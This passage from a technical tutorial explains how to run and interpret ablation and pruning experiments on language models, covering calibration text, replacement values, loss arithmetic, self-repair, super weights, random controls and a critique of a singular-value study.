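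| WikiText-2 | 6.47 | 48.18 | 11.44 | 61.4% |
| Penn Treebank | 7.74 | 14.93 | 11.81 | 58.6% |
| C4 | 7.05 | 42.52 | 10.10 | 61.2% |

On every corpus, the model calibrated on that corpus has the lowest perplexity. The margin is huge on Penn Treebank, and someone who both calibrated and tested on it would have picked the model with the lowest accuracy.

Calibration text can also change which weights a method removes. Wanda, a pruning method, scores each weight by its absolute size times the norm (overall size) of the input it multiplies, measured over the calibration text. For example, if weights of 0.5 and 0.2 have inputs with norms of 4 and 5 on novels, they score 2 and 1. If the first norm is the same on code but the second is 20, the second weight scores 4 and ranks above the first.

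The first broad study of such effects was *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023). Williams and Aletras compressed nine models with four methods, using ten separate samples from each of five sources of text. Two of the methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, delete weights, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. When they used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, accuracy on BoolQ ranged from 66.4% to 73.0% across ten samples of C4. Average accuracy over all samples and tasks varied less between sources, from 52.0% with Wikipedia to 54.0% with RefinedWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages. With Wanda, it ranged only from 52.2% to 52.7%.

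These averages are less reassuring than they look. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured how much of the original performance survived in each area. With SparseGPT, they found:

| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
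| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Equal mix of four kinds of text | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

The calibration text hardly mattered for commonsense questions, so testing only those would have missed the collapse on code. That collapse is probably related to C4's filters, which dropped every page with a curly bracket to exclude source code.

SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the remaining ones, so its results exaggerate how much the text affects the choice. Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so it tests this effect more cleanly. With Wanda, the mixed text beat C4 by only 3.8 points on average over the four areas, compared with 18.8 for SparseGPT. But on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda retained 8.7% of the coding performance with C4 and 46.1% with the mix, so on that model at least, the choice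 of weights depended heavily on the text.

The effect of the calibration text also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) finds that accuracy varies a good deal with the calibration text on sentiment classification and the easier ARC questions, but is fairly stable on several other tasks, including paraphrase detection.

It is less clear which properties of the text matter. *NIRVANA* (2025) suggests that how coherent a sample looks to a human reader may not be the main factor. Xu and colleagues compared 15 sources and found that pruning with Wanda tended to leave worse general performance when the text was more repetitive (a correlation of −0.79). This was the only one of their 48 correlations that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. With 15 sources, the result is hardly conclusive, but it is another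 reason to remove BookCorpus's duplicates.

All these experiments measure pruned models, which shows only indirectly how much the scores changed. *GRASPrune* also varies the text used to choose which structures to keep and gets average accuracies between 59.4% and 62.1%. This doesn't establish its conclusion that the ranking is "reasonably stable", because different rankings can lead to similar averages. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with Wanda on LLaMA-3.1-8B, four calibration sources gave overall averages within 0.9 points of each other, but code scores that differed by about 7 points. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) checks more directly how stable each neuron's rank is when the text changes. This is easy to do for large components. For a model with 32 blocks, one can measure the perplexity increase for each block on two corpora and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

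### A default protocol

For someone with no special reason to do otherwise, the following is a reasonable starting point:

1. Use held-out text from the model's own training sources if it exists, such as the Pile's test set for Pythia. Otherwise, use varied text published after the model's training ended. Add a second corpus of a different kind. Use BookCorpus mainly to reproduce earlier results or to study fiction.
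2. Remove duplicate documents and repeated notices, and only then assign whole documents to calibration or test. Otherwise, copies of the same book can end up on both sides.
3. Take one extract from a random position in each of several hundred documents, and record the source of each so that the loss can be split by domain later.
4. Use windows of 2,048 tokens, or the model's maximum if that is shorter. Score each token once, and don't let a window run from one document into the next.
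5. Fix the rule for the start token, and run every version of the model on the same tokens at the same numerical precision.
6. Save the loss of every token, and resample whole documents to get a confidence interval.
7. Report the intact model's perplexity and the change in loss, along with the exact edition of the corpus, the window, the stride and the number of documents. Add bits per byte when comparing models with different tokenizers.

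The first thing to check is the intact model's perplexity on the chosen text. If it is far lower than on new text of the same kind, the model may have memorised the passages, or they may be very repetitive. If it is surprisingly high, the cause may be formatting. For example, the BookCorpus files that Bandy and Vincent examined split contractions into two words, which is rare in ordinary text.

It is also a bad sign if a handful of documents account for most of an increase, or if the increase disappears without the repeated notices. If the ranking changes between two samples of the same corpus, the samples are too small. If it is stable within each corpus but differs between them, a larger sample will not help. For example, in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that which of two pruned models was better depended on whether they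 tested on WikiText-2 or C4. Each ranking may be right for its own kind of text, and a claim about general text would need a broader mix.

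## Removing a component and scoring the change

With the text chosen, the experiment itself has five steps:

1. Choose the unit to remove.
2. Choose what the rest of the model receives in place of that unit's output.
3. Run the altered model on the text and save the loss of every token.
4. Subtract the intact model's losses, restore the unit, and repeat with the next one.
5. Remove random units of the same size for comparison.

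Running the model is routine, but the other steps involve choices that can change the scores and sometimes the ranking.

### The unit

A whole matrix is a poor unit to remove when measuring the importance of weights in a LLaMA model, because removing a block's seven matrices one at a time gives only three different scores. Zeroing either the value matrix or the attention-output matrix makes attention add nothing to the vectors. Zeroing any one of the gate, up-projection and down-projection matrices makes the feed-forward part output zero, because the gate's output multiplies that of the up-projection. (LLaMA's matrices have no added constants, and its nonlinear function turns zero into zero.) Zeroing either the query or key matrix makes every attention score zero, so each head outputs the plain average of the values at the current and earlier positions.

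The up-projection and down-projection would therefore get exactly the same perplexity increase, though they have different functions. Removing only part of a matrix, such as a group of singular directions, avoids this problem.

### The replacement

The rest of the model expects a vector from each component, so an ablation has to supply one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options:

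- Zero ablation supplies a vector of zeros. Deleting a block or a head amounts to this.
- Mean ablation supplies the component's average output over a sample of text.
- Resample ablation supplies the component's output on some other, randomly chosen text.
- Counterfactual ablation supplies its output on a matched text, for example the same sentence with different names.
- Optimal ablation, their own proposal, supplies the constant vector that does the least damage.

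A component's score can depend heavily on what replaces its output. Suppose that a component outputs a single number, 4.9 for half of the tokens and 5.1 for the other half, and that the loss rises by 0.1 times the squared error in this number. Zero ablation raises the loss by 2.501 nats, resample ablation by 0.002 and mean ablation by 0.001. The increase under zero ablation is large because later layers need a number near 5, even though the component carries almost no information about the text.

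Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage that replacing a component's output can do. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the text. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement. In their example, a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that information, it can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

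To keep spoofing to a minimum, they choose the constant

a* = the a that minimises the average of D(M(x), M(x, a))

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction for text x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and D is the KL divergence. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. With the true optimum, the score cannot be higher than with any other replacement that is independent of the text. Zero and the mean are constants too, and a random replacement scores the average of many constants, which cannot be lower than the best of them.

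They tested this on the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward parts of GPT-2, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John":

| Replacement | Average score (KL divergence) | Optimal score as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
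| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation gave a score nine times as high as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing. The choice of replacement value also affected how components ranked. Of the methods compared, zero ablation produced the ranking least similar to that of counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the older methods where suitable pairs of sentences exist. Novels and web pages usually have no obvious matched text.

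These figures come from one small model and one type of sentence, so the shares could be quite different on general text. The score also differs from a perplexity increase because it compares the altered model's predictions with the intact model's rather than with the actual next token. This comparison uses the whole predicted distribution, so it needs less text. It also detects changes that cancel out in the average loss, but it counts every change as damage, even an improvement. With the ordinary loss, a fitted constant could make the altered model better than the intact one, because fitting it is a small amount of training. The constant should be fitted on calibration text and scored on test text.

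When Li and Janson remove a component, they leave its output at the start token unchanged, because that output is the same for every text and attention heads may use it. Deleting the component's weights changes that output too.

Zero ablation is the right test for compression, because the shortened model will run without the component. For studying what information a component carries, mean ablation is better than zero ablation and takes little extra work. Optimal ablation is worth the effort when there are only a few components to test.

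### Loss difference, ratio and perplexity increase

If a removal raises the loss by ΔL, and the intact model has a perplexity of PPL₀, then

perplexity ratio = exp(ΔL)

perplexity increase = PPL₀ × (exp(ΔL) − 1)

For one model and one text, PPL₀ is fixed, so all three measures rank single components identically.

The same increase in loss produces a larger absolute increase in perplexity when the baseline perplexity is higher. A removal that raises the loss by 0.1 nats raises perplexity by 1.05 in a model with a baseline of 10, and by 2.10 in a model with a baseline of 20. The ratio of perplexity after the removal to perplexity before it is 1.105 in both models.

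Perplexity increases from separate removals also can't be added together, even when the removals have independent effects on the loss. With a baseline perplexity of 10, a removal that raises the loss by 0.5 nats raises perplexity by 6.5. Two such independent removals raise the loss by 1 nat and perplexity by 17.2. Adding the two perplexity increases gives only 13.0, so a reader might conclude that the components interact, but the extra 4.2 arises entirely because perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

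Loss difference and perplexity increase can rank components in opposite orders when averaged over several texts. Suppose that removing component A raises the loss by 0.2 nats on a text with a baseline perplexity of 10 and has no effect on a text with a baseline of 50, while removing component B has no effect on the first text and raises the loss by 0.1 nats on the second. A has the higher average loss difference (0.1 nats compared with 0.05), but B has the higher average perplexity increase (2.6 compared with 1.1).

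It is best to do all the arithmetic in nats and convert to perplexity at the end, if at all. To check whether two components really interact, one can calculate

interaction = ΔL(both) − ΔL(first) − ΔL(second)

which is zero if their effects on the loss are independent.

### Removing one part after another

Most published uses of these scores are in compression, where researchers must decide the order in which to remove many components. The best-known results are mainly of historical interest because they come from 2023 and 2024 models, but the procedures are still good templates.

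The simplest method is one-shot removal, which Kim and colleagues used in *Shortened LLaMA*. They scored every block on 10 random samples from BookCorpus, then deleted all the lowest-scoring blocks at once. Removing the first or last blocks raised perplexity sharply, while removing some of the others barely changed it. Ten samples seemed to be enough, since using 1,000 lowered the pruned LLaMA-7B's WikiText-2 perplexity only from 17.7 to 17.4.

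However, these perplexities were measured after light retraining, which may have evened out differences between choices of blocks. Retraining can have a larger effect than anything else in such an experiment. When Kim and colleagues removed 60% of Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, perplexity was 68.9 after light retraining, which takes less than a day on one processor, and 17.1 after about two weeks of further pretraining on eight processors. Neither number is an ablation score, because ablation scores are measured without retraining.

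*BlockPruner* is iterative and requires no retraining. Zhong and colleagues treat the attention part and the feed-forward part of each block as separate units, so a model with 32 blocks has 64 of them. Their algorithm is:

1. Remove each remaining unit in turn, and compute the perplexity on the calibration text.
2. Permanently delete the unit whose removal gives the lowest perplexity.
3. Score all the remaining units again in the shortened model.
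4. Continue until the chosen number of units is gone.

Deleting 16 of 64 units takes 904 runs over the calibration text, compared with 64 for one-shot removal. The calibration text was 256 samples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, so the scores measure importance for that kind of text rather than for pretraining text. Removing about 22% of Llama-2-7B's weights raised its WikiText-2 perplexity from 5.47 to 11.51 and lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 60.2%.

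The algorithm deleted attention parts first, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that attention is more redundant. The order alone is weak evidence, because an attention part of LLaMA-7B has about 67 million weights and a feed-forward part has about 135 million. They also made a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of weights deleted. Deleting only attention parts did less harm than deleting only feed-forward parts until about 17% of the weights were gone. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

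Zhong and colleagues also tried their method without the repeated scoring. Average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 55.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 60.5% to 40.8% for Qwen1.5-14B. This looks like a strong case for iteration, but a newer comparison is much less favourable. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed whole blocks from three models with seven search methods, all calibrated on C4. Here are the perplexities after one-shot and iterative removal of nine blocks, on C4 and on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels:

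| Model | C4, one-shot | C4, iterative | LAMBADA, one-shot | LAMBADA, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 23.25 | 22.18 | 40.65 | 42.92 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 22.71 | 21.71 | 41.02 | 93.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.51 | 23.97 | 42.97 | 38.92 |

Iteration improved results on C4 for every model, though only slightly for the LLaMA models. On LAMBADA, it improved results for one model, but made them slightly worse for another and much worse for the third. The iterative search may have overfit the calibration text, since it tries more combinations. The comparison used a single random seed, so the small differences are weak evidence.

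The size of the removed units may explain part of the disagreement. A block's attention and feed-forward parts work closely together, and scoring them one at a time could miss this. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim and colleagues removed about a third of LLaMA-7B in one shot, then lightly retrained it. Perplexity was 38.9 when they removed separate parts and 23.1 when they removed whole blocks. With repeated scoring, however, Zhong and colleagues got slightly better accuracy from removing separate parts. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether unit size explains the disagreement.

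The sensitivity search in *ASVD* truncates one matrix at a time to nine different sizes, from 10% to 90% of its original number of weights, and measures perplexity on 32 samples of Wikipedia text each time. This takes 2,016 runs for the 224 matrices in the blocks of a 7B LLaMA model. An algorithm then picks one size for each matrix so that the whole model meets a target. The algorithm assumes that the effects of different truncations are independent, so if two matrices can each make up for the loss of the other, both could look safe to cut.

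The percentages are shares of the original number of weights, not of the singular values. After truncating an m × n matrix to k singular values, the model stores it as two thinner matrices with k(m + n) weights in total. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, "90%" therefore means keeping 1,843 singular values, or only 45% of them.

Yuan and colleagues also scale the matrix before truncating it. They multiply each column by the square root of the average size of its input, and undo this afterwards. The singular values are therefore those of the scaled matrix, and directions that receive large inputs are more likely to be kept. When they made LLaMA-7B 5% smaller, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 to 2,800 with plain truncation, to 136 with the sensitivity search, and to 5.78 with both the search and the scaling. In nats, the search and the scaling helped about equally (3.0 and 3.2), although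 the search produced a much larger drop in perplexity.

### Small increases and backup components

A component can contribute heavily to the intact model's output and still score close to zero, because another component compensates for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7B model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's influence on the model's top answer in two ways, using prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

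The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and recomputes all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

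In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain this compensation. The compensation was only partial. McGrath and colleagues measured logits on factual prompts, so we can't infer from their results how often self-repair hides an effect on the perplexity of general text. Later papers on related questions include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

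Removing components in pairs exposes a backup. These made-up examples show three patterns, all in nats:

| Relation between A and B | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can replace the other | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | +0.46 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B only passes on what A supplies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

LLaMA-7B has 496 pairs of blocks, few enough to test, but its 523,776 pairs of attention heads are too many. A control that takes less compute is to record the outputs of all later layers in the intact model, then ablate the component while feeding in the recorded outputs. Later layers can no longer compensate, so the change in loss reflects only the component's direct effect. If the direct effect is large but the ordinary score is small, there is probably a backup, and one can test only the pairs that combine that component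 with the later ones that changed most. A small direct effect with a large ordinary score is not a sign of self-repair, because many components affect the output mainly through later layers.

A component with a small score and a backup can safely be deleted on its own, but the score can mislead if the backup might be deleted too. A one-shot method could delete both A and B because each had a score of 0.02. An iterative method would score B again after deleting A, get 0.48, and probably keep it.

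### Huge increases and general breakdown

At the other extreme, a few individual weights seem to matter more than whole blocks. Yu and colleagues called these super weights, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated their experiment. Zeroing the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had listed raised OLMo-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 9.59 to 42,024. That is an increase in loss of 8.4 nats per token, and nearly as bad as assigning equal probability to every token in OLMo's vocabulary of about 50,000.

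It would be wrong to conclude that those weights store most of what the model knows. Super weights are mostly in the down-projections, where they produce extremely large activations. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the smaller OLMo-1B, and the same nine positions caused the largest spikes in every sample. Something that is present whatever the text is about can hardly carry much information about the text. More likely, the rest of the model has adapted to the spikes, and their absence throws off nearly everything that follows. Not all of the model's abilities were gone, either. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the easier ARC questions correctly, down from 73.3%, while guessing would give about 25%. (OLMo-1B did fall almost to that level, at 27.0%.)

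If removing a component breaks the model generally, loss rises on almost every token, including easy-to-predict ones such as the second half of a common word. Removing a component with a more specific role should raise loss mainly on certain tokens or kinds of text. There is little point in looking for such a pattern when perplexity is close to the vocabulary size, because the model then does about as well as guessing uniformly.

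Two controls help interpret the change. The first replaces the component's output with its mean instead of zero. If the loss returns almost to normal, the model depended on a constant, as in the example of the number near 5, and the component carries little information about the text to later layers. The second shrinks the component gradually, say to 90%, 75% and 50% of its size, and compares token losses while the model still works.

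Large weights are not always super weights. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this conclusion is too strong because in those models they chose weights by size rather than by the spikes they cause, and so may have missed the super weights.

### Comparison with random removals

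Suppose that removing four attention heads raises the loss by 0.03 nats. Whether this is a large increase depends on how much removing other sets of four heads raises the loss. The four heads are unusually important if removing each of 20 random sets of four from the same blocks raises the loss by only 0.005 to 0.02 nats, but not if those increases range from 0.02 to 0.06 nats. A chosen set that is no different from a random one has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of raising the loss more than all 20 random sets, provided that the experimenter chose it without having seen its score on the same text.

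The random sets should match the chosen one in type, depth and number of weights. Removing a component with a large output may do more damage than removing others simply because it changes the activations more. To separate the effect of size from that of direction, a second control leaves the component in place and adds a random vector of the same length as its output, much as Quemy did when perturbing GPT-2's activations. If the random vector does as much harm, the direction that the component writes to matters no more than a random one.

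Subramanian and colleagues give a good example of a matched control, though for training rather than removal. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy on the easier ARC questions dropped from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 random weights in the down-projections instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, so the problem was the choice of weights rather than their number.

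A control can also be too easy to beat. Removing one random weight out of 6.7 billion will almost never matter, so comparing a super weight with a random one proves little. Other weights of similar size are a better test. If seven of LLaMA-7B's 32 blocks are removed at random, there is about an 80% chance that they include at least one of the first four or last two, which Kim and colleagues exempted from removal in some of their tests. A selection method could beat most random sets just by avoiding those six blocks, so the random sets should avoid them too.

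## A worked case: removing singular values one tenth at a time

Staats and colleagues, who work in theoretical physics at Leipzig University, used ablations to test an unusual claim. They thought that one could tell which parts of a weight matrix a model had learned from the singular values alone, without running the model on any text. If so, removing those parts should do the most damage. Between versions of the study, they added perplexity to accuracy as a measure of damage, and their account of the smallest singular values changed too:

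| Version | Removal experiments | Account of the smallest singular values |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | BERT, accuracy | Some look learned, but removing them hurt one task and not another |
| February 2025 | Pythia, perplexity; BERT, accuracy | They matter in some types of matrix, and especially after fine-tuning |
| NeurIPS 2025 (a machine-learning conference) | Perplexity, and tests after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, the smallest decile can be the third most influential |

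### The singular values of a random matrix

Before training, a model's matrices contain random numbers, but their singular values are quite predictable. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and suppose that its entries are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Practically all of its singular values then lie between two limits:

ν₋ = σ√n × (1 − √(m/n))

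ν₊ = σ√n × (1 + √(m/n))

How densely they fill this range is given by the Marchenko-Pastur law:

P(ν) = (n/m) × √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π σ² n ν)

The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but a matrix with a thousand rows comes very close.

In Pythia-410m, the query matrix is 1,024 by 1,024. If its entries are initialized randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, its singular values initially range from 0 to 1.28, with many close to zero. The up-projection is 1,024 by 4,096, so with the same standard deviation its singular values range from 0.64 to 1.92, and none are close to zero.

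This affects how much an experimenter removes with each decile. A natural measure of a matrix's size is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Under the law, the largest decile of singular values in a random square matrix accounts for about 31% of this sum, and the smallest for less than 0.1%. In a random up-projection, the smallest decile accounts for about 3%. Removing the bottom decile thus changes a query matrix much less than an up-projection, at least before training.

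### Departures from the law

Training moves some singular values away from the law's predictions. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) found that most singular values of trained networks still matched the random-matrix predictions, which suggested that they were random. In their work on transformers, Staats and colleagues treat the law as a "zero information hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, the matrix looks random except where its singular values depart from the law, and there the model has probably learned something.

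Staats and colleagues examined BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices departed from the law much more than the attention-output matrices did. Pythia's value matrices had more large outliers in block 20 than in block 2. The up-projections and down-projections in the middle of Pythia had some singular values larger than a random matrix would have and others smaller.

An outlier might have nothing to do with language, so they also compared each matrix with its inputs. The singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the input directions that the matrix stretches by the corresponding singular values. The vectors f₁, f₂ and so on are the principal directions along which the inputs vary, here on text from Wikipedia or BookCorpus. For each singular vector, the overlap is its best match among the principal directions:

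Oₖ = max over j of (vₖ · fⱼ)

These vectors all have length 1, so an overlap of 1 means two directions are the same. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match would have an overlap of about 0.12. In an up-projection of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was considerably lower in between. In block 10 of Pythia, the directions with large singular values began to overlap with the inputs within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest did so only late in training.

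How can a direction matter if the matrix barely amplifies it? For an input x, direction k contributes

νₖ × (vₖ · x)

to the output, so its contribution also depends on how far the input extends along it. If inputs typically have a component of 10 along a direction with a singular value of 0.3, the contribution is 3. A direction with a singular value of 2 and a typical component of 1 contributes only 2. Staats and colleagues add that in a matrix that isn't square, every singular value starts well above zero, so training can make one direction count for less relative to the others by shrinking its singular value. A small singular value may then be the result of learning. In a square matrix, many singular values are near zero from the start.

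The singular values alone are weaker evidence than the overlaps. The limits of the law depend on σ, which Staats and colleagues estimate from each trained matrix because regularisation (a pressure towards smaller weights during training) has shrunk some matrices a lot. But large outliers inflate this estimate. Suppose a random matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 has limits of 0.5 and 1.5, and training turns ten of its singular values into outliers of 5. The estimate of σ rises by 11%, and the lower limit moves to 0.56. About 30 ordinary singular values now fall below the limit and look like small outliers. But they would not overlap with the inputs, so the overlaps that the study found at the low end are hard to explain by an inflated σ.

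Agreement with the law is also a poor sign that part of a matrix is useless, because the law covers only the sizes of the singular values and not the directions that go with them. Multiplying a trained matrix on both sides by random orthogonal matrices would leave every singular value the same, but the model would almost certainly stop working.

In an appendix to the February 2025 version, Staats and colleagues report a similar result for a small image-recognition network. They trained it once normally and once with the first two layers frozen at their random starting values, reaching 53.5% and 46% accuracy respectively. They then removed singular values from those two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The normally trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers did no better than guessing. Its later layers had evidently learned to work with those particular random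 values. A network can therefore depend on random weights. Comparing a matrix with the law can show at most what training changed, so an ablation is still needed to find what the model depends on.

### Accuracy on BoolQ and WiC

In the October 2024 version, Staats and colleagues judged the removals by BERT's accuracy on BoolQ, using five random seeds. The intact model answered 73.6% of the questions correctly. The small singular values of the key matrices looked learned in the random-matrix test. Removing them did not hurt accuracy on BoolQ, but it did on WiC, a task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

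A component could easily matter to BERT without visibly lowering its BoolQ score. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score only about 12 points lower than the intact BERT, and the effect of all the useful information in the weights has to show up within that range. Using five seeds reduces the noise from individual fine-tuning runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run answers the same ones.

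Two tasks are too few to conclude from WiC that the small singular values of the key matrices help BERT distinguish word meanings. WiC may simply be more sensitive to damage of any kind. One could test this by removing other deciles of the key matrices whose loss does equal damage to BERT's prediction of hidden words. If WiC accuracy falls as much, the original result is little evidence of what the small singular values contribute.

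The explanation based on shrinking singular values is meant for matrices that aren't square, so it doesn't account for BERT's key matrices, which are square.

### Perplexity increase by matrix type

In the February 2025 version, Staats and colleagues measured perplexity on Pythia-410m, which can predict text without any fine-tuning. Removing singular values from a matrix W gives

W̃ = US̃Vᵀ

where S̃ has zeros in place of the removed singular values. They chose one type of matrix, such as the query matrix, removed the same decile from the matrices of that type in every block, and recorded the perplexity increase on BookCorpus.

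These are large ablations. Every query matrix in Pythia-410m has 1,024 singular values, so a decile contains about 102, and removing it from all 24 blocks deletes some 2,450 directions at once. With six types of matrix and ten deciles, the design gives 60 scores. They have the following pattern:

| Matrix type | Largest decile | Other deciles |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Large increase | Further increases, which shrink towards the smallest singular values |
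| Attention-output | Large increase, but only a few singular values matter much | Little effect |
| Up-projection and down-projection | Large increase | The smallest decile does more damage than the middle ones |

The result for the up-projections and down-projections is the most interesting. If damage depended only on how much of the matrix was removed, removing the smallest decile would do the least damage, because in a random matrix of that shape it accounts for 3% of the total, compared with 8 to 10% for each of the two middle deciles. The middle deciles also serve as a control. All the deciles contain equal numbers of directions from the same matrices, so the middle ones show how much damage removing that many directions usually does.

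It is less clear what causes the damage. Setting a singular value to zero is a zero ablation, so the smallest decile might matter mainly because later layers expect a constant from it. The overlaps can't settle this, since Staats and colleagues subtracted the mean of the inputs before they computed the principal directions. Mean ablation could, and it is easy to do in Pythia, whose matrices each come with a vector of added constants b. When removing direction r, one adds its average contribution to those constants:

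b̃ = b + νᵣ (vᵣ · x̄) uᵣ

where x̄ is the average input and uᵣ is the output direction that belongs to νᵣ.

Each score also covers a whole decile across all blocks, so it doesn't show which blocks or singular values account for the change. In block 10 of Pythia, the smallest singular values of the down-projection had singular vectors that overlapped with the inputs, but in block 15 they didn't. One would expect removing them to do more damage in block 10, but this can't be confirmed when they are removed from all blocks at once. A decile's large score could also come from just five of its 102 singular values. Rerunning the most interesting deciles one block at a time would take only 24 more runs per decile.

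The division into deciles is partly arbitrary for query and key matrices. Attention scores depend on the product of queries and keys, so multiplying one head's queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But this moves the head's directions up the ranking of singular values in the query matrix and down the ranking in the key matrix, so a direction could be in the first decile of one version of the model and the third decile of another. Regularisation tends to keep the two matrices at similar sizes, which limits the problem in practice. Still, a finding such as "the third decile of the query matrix matters" may not hold for another model with the same behaviour.

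### Removal before and after fine-tuning

Researchers had disagreed about whether small singular values were worth keeping. Hsu and colleagues, in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022), found that they could be essential, whereas others reported better performance after removing them. Staats and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings by noting that Hsu and colleagues had fine-tuned their models before compressing them, while the others had evaluated theirs without further fine-tuning.

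To test the idea, they fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ and removed a decile of singular values either before or after fine-tuning. They removed it from all of the model's matrices except the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Removing the largest decile was very harmful either way. Removing the smallest decile before fine-tuning made no clear difference, as accuracy stayed within the error bars of the five seeds, but removing it after fine-tuning made accuracy drop sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning. The abstract of the final paper adds that the smallest decile "can be the third most influential part of the spectrum" after fine-tuning.

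It is sound practical advice not to assume that the smallest singular values of a fine-tuned model are safe to delete. But the conclusion about when they become important doesn't follow, because only the second procedure is an ablation. In the first, the model is fine-tuned after the removal and can repair the damage, because setting a singular value to zero doesn't stop training from filling the same direction again.

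Suppose a matrix has singular values of 5 and 0.1, and answering BoolQ questions requires the second to be 0.4. If we remove the second value before fine-tuning, fine-tuning raises it from 0 to 0.4 and the model works. If we fine-tune first, the second value rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but it is still the smaller of the two, so we remove it and ruin the model. This reproduces the result exactly, even though the original 0.1 was useless. But the result would be the same if the 0.1 had been essential to the pretrained model, as long as fine-tuning could make up for its loss.

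There are really four cases:

| When the removal takes place | No training afterwards | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Not tested on BERT | Smallest decile hardly matters |
| After fine-tuning | Smallest decile matters a lot | Not tested |

The two results are on a diagonal, so they differ in both when the removal happens and whether the model has a chance to recover. The top left case is hard to test because BERT can't answer BoolQ questions until it is fine-tuned, but one can instead measure how well it predicts hidden words. A short second round of fine-tuning after the removal would be enough to test the bottom right case. If accuracy came back quickly, the smallest decile would be important but easy to replace.

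The Pythia experiment also counts against the word "only". That model had no task-specific fine-tuning, but the smallest tenth of the singular values in its up-projections and down-projections still mattered more than the middle tenths.

A more direct test of what fine-tuning adds would be to undo it only along the input directions of the smallest tenth of the singular values. This means replacing the fine-tuned matrix's effect on those directions with the pretrained matrix's effect and leaving everything else unchanged. If accuracy fell as much as it does when those singular values are set to zero, the content that matters came from fine-tuning, but if accuracy held up, the pretrained content was already sufficient.

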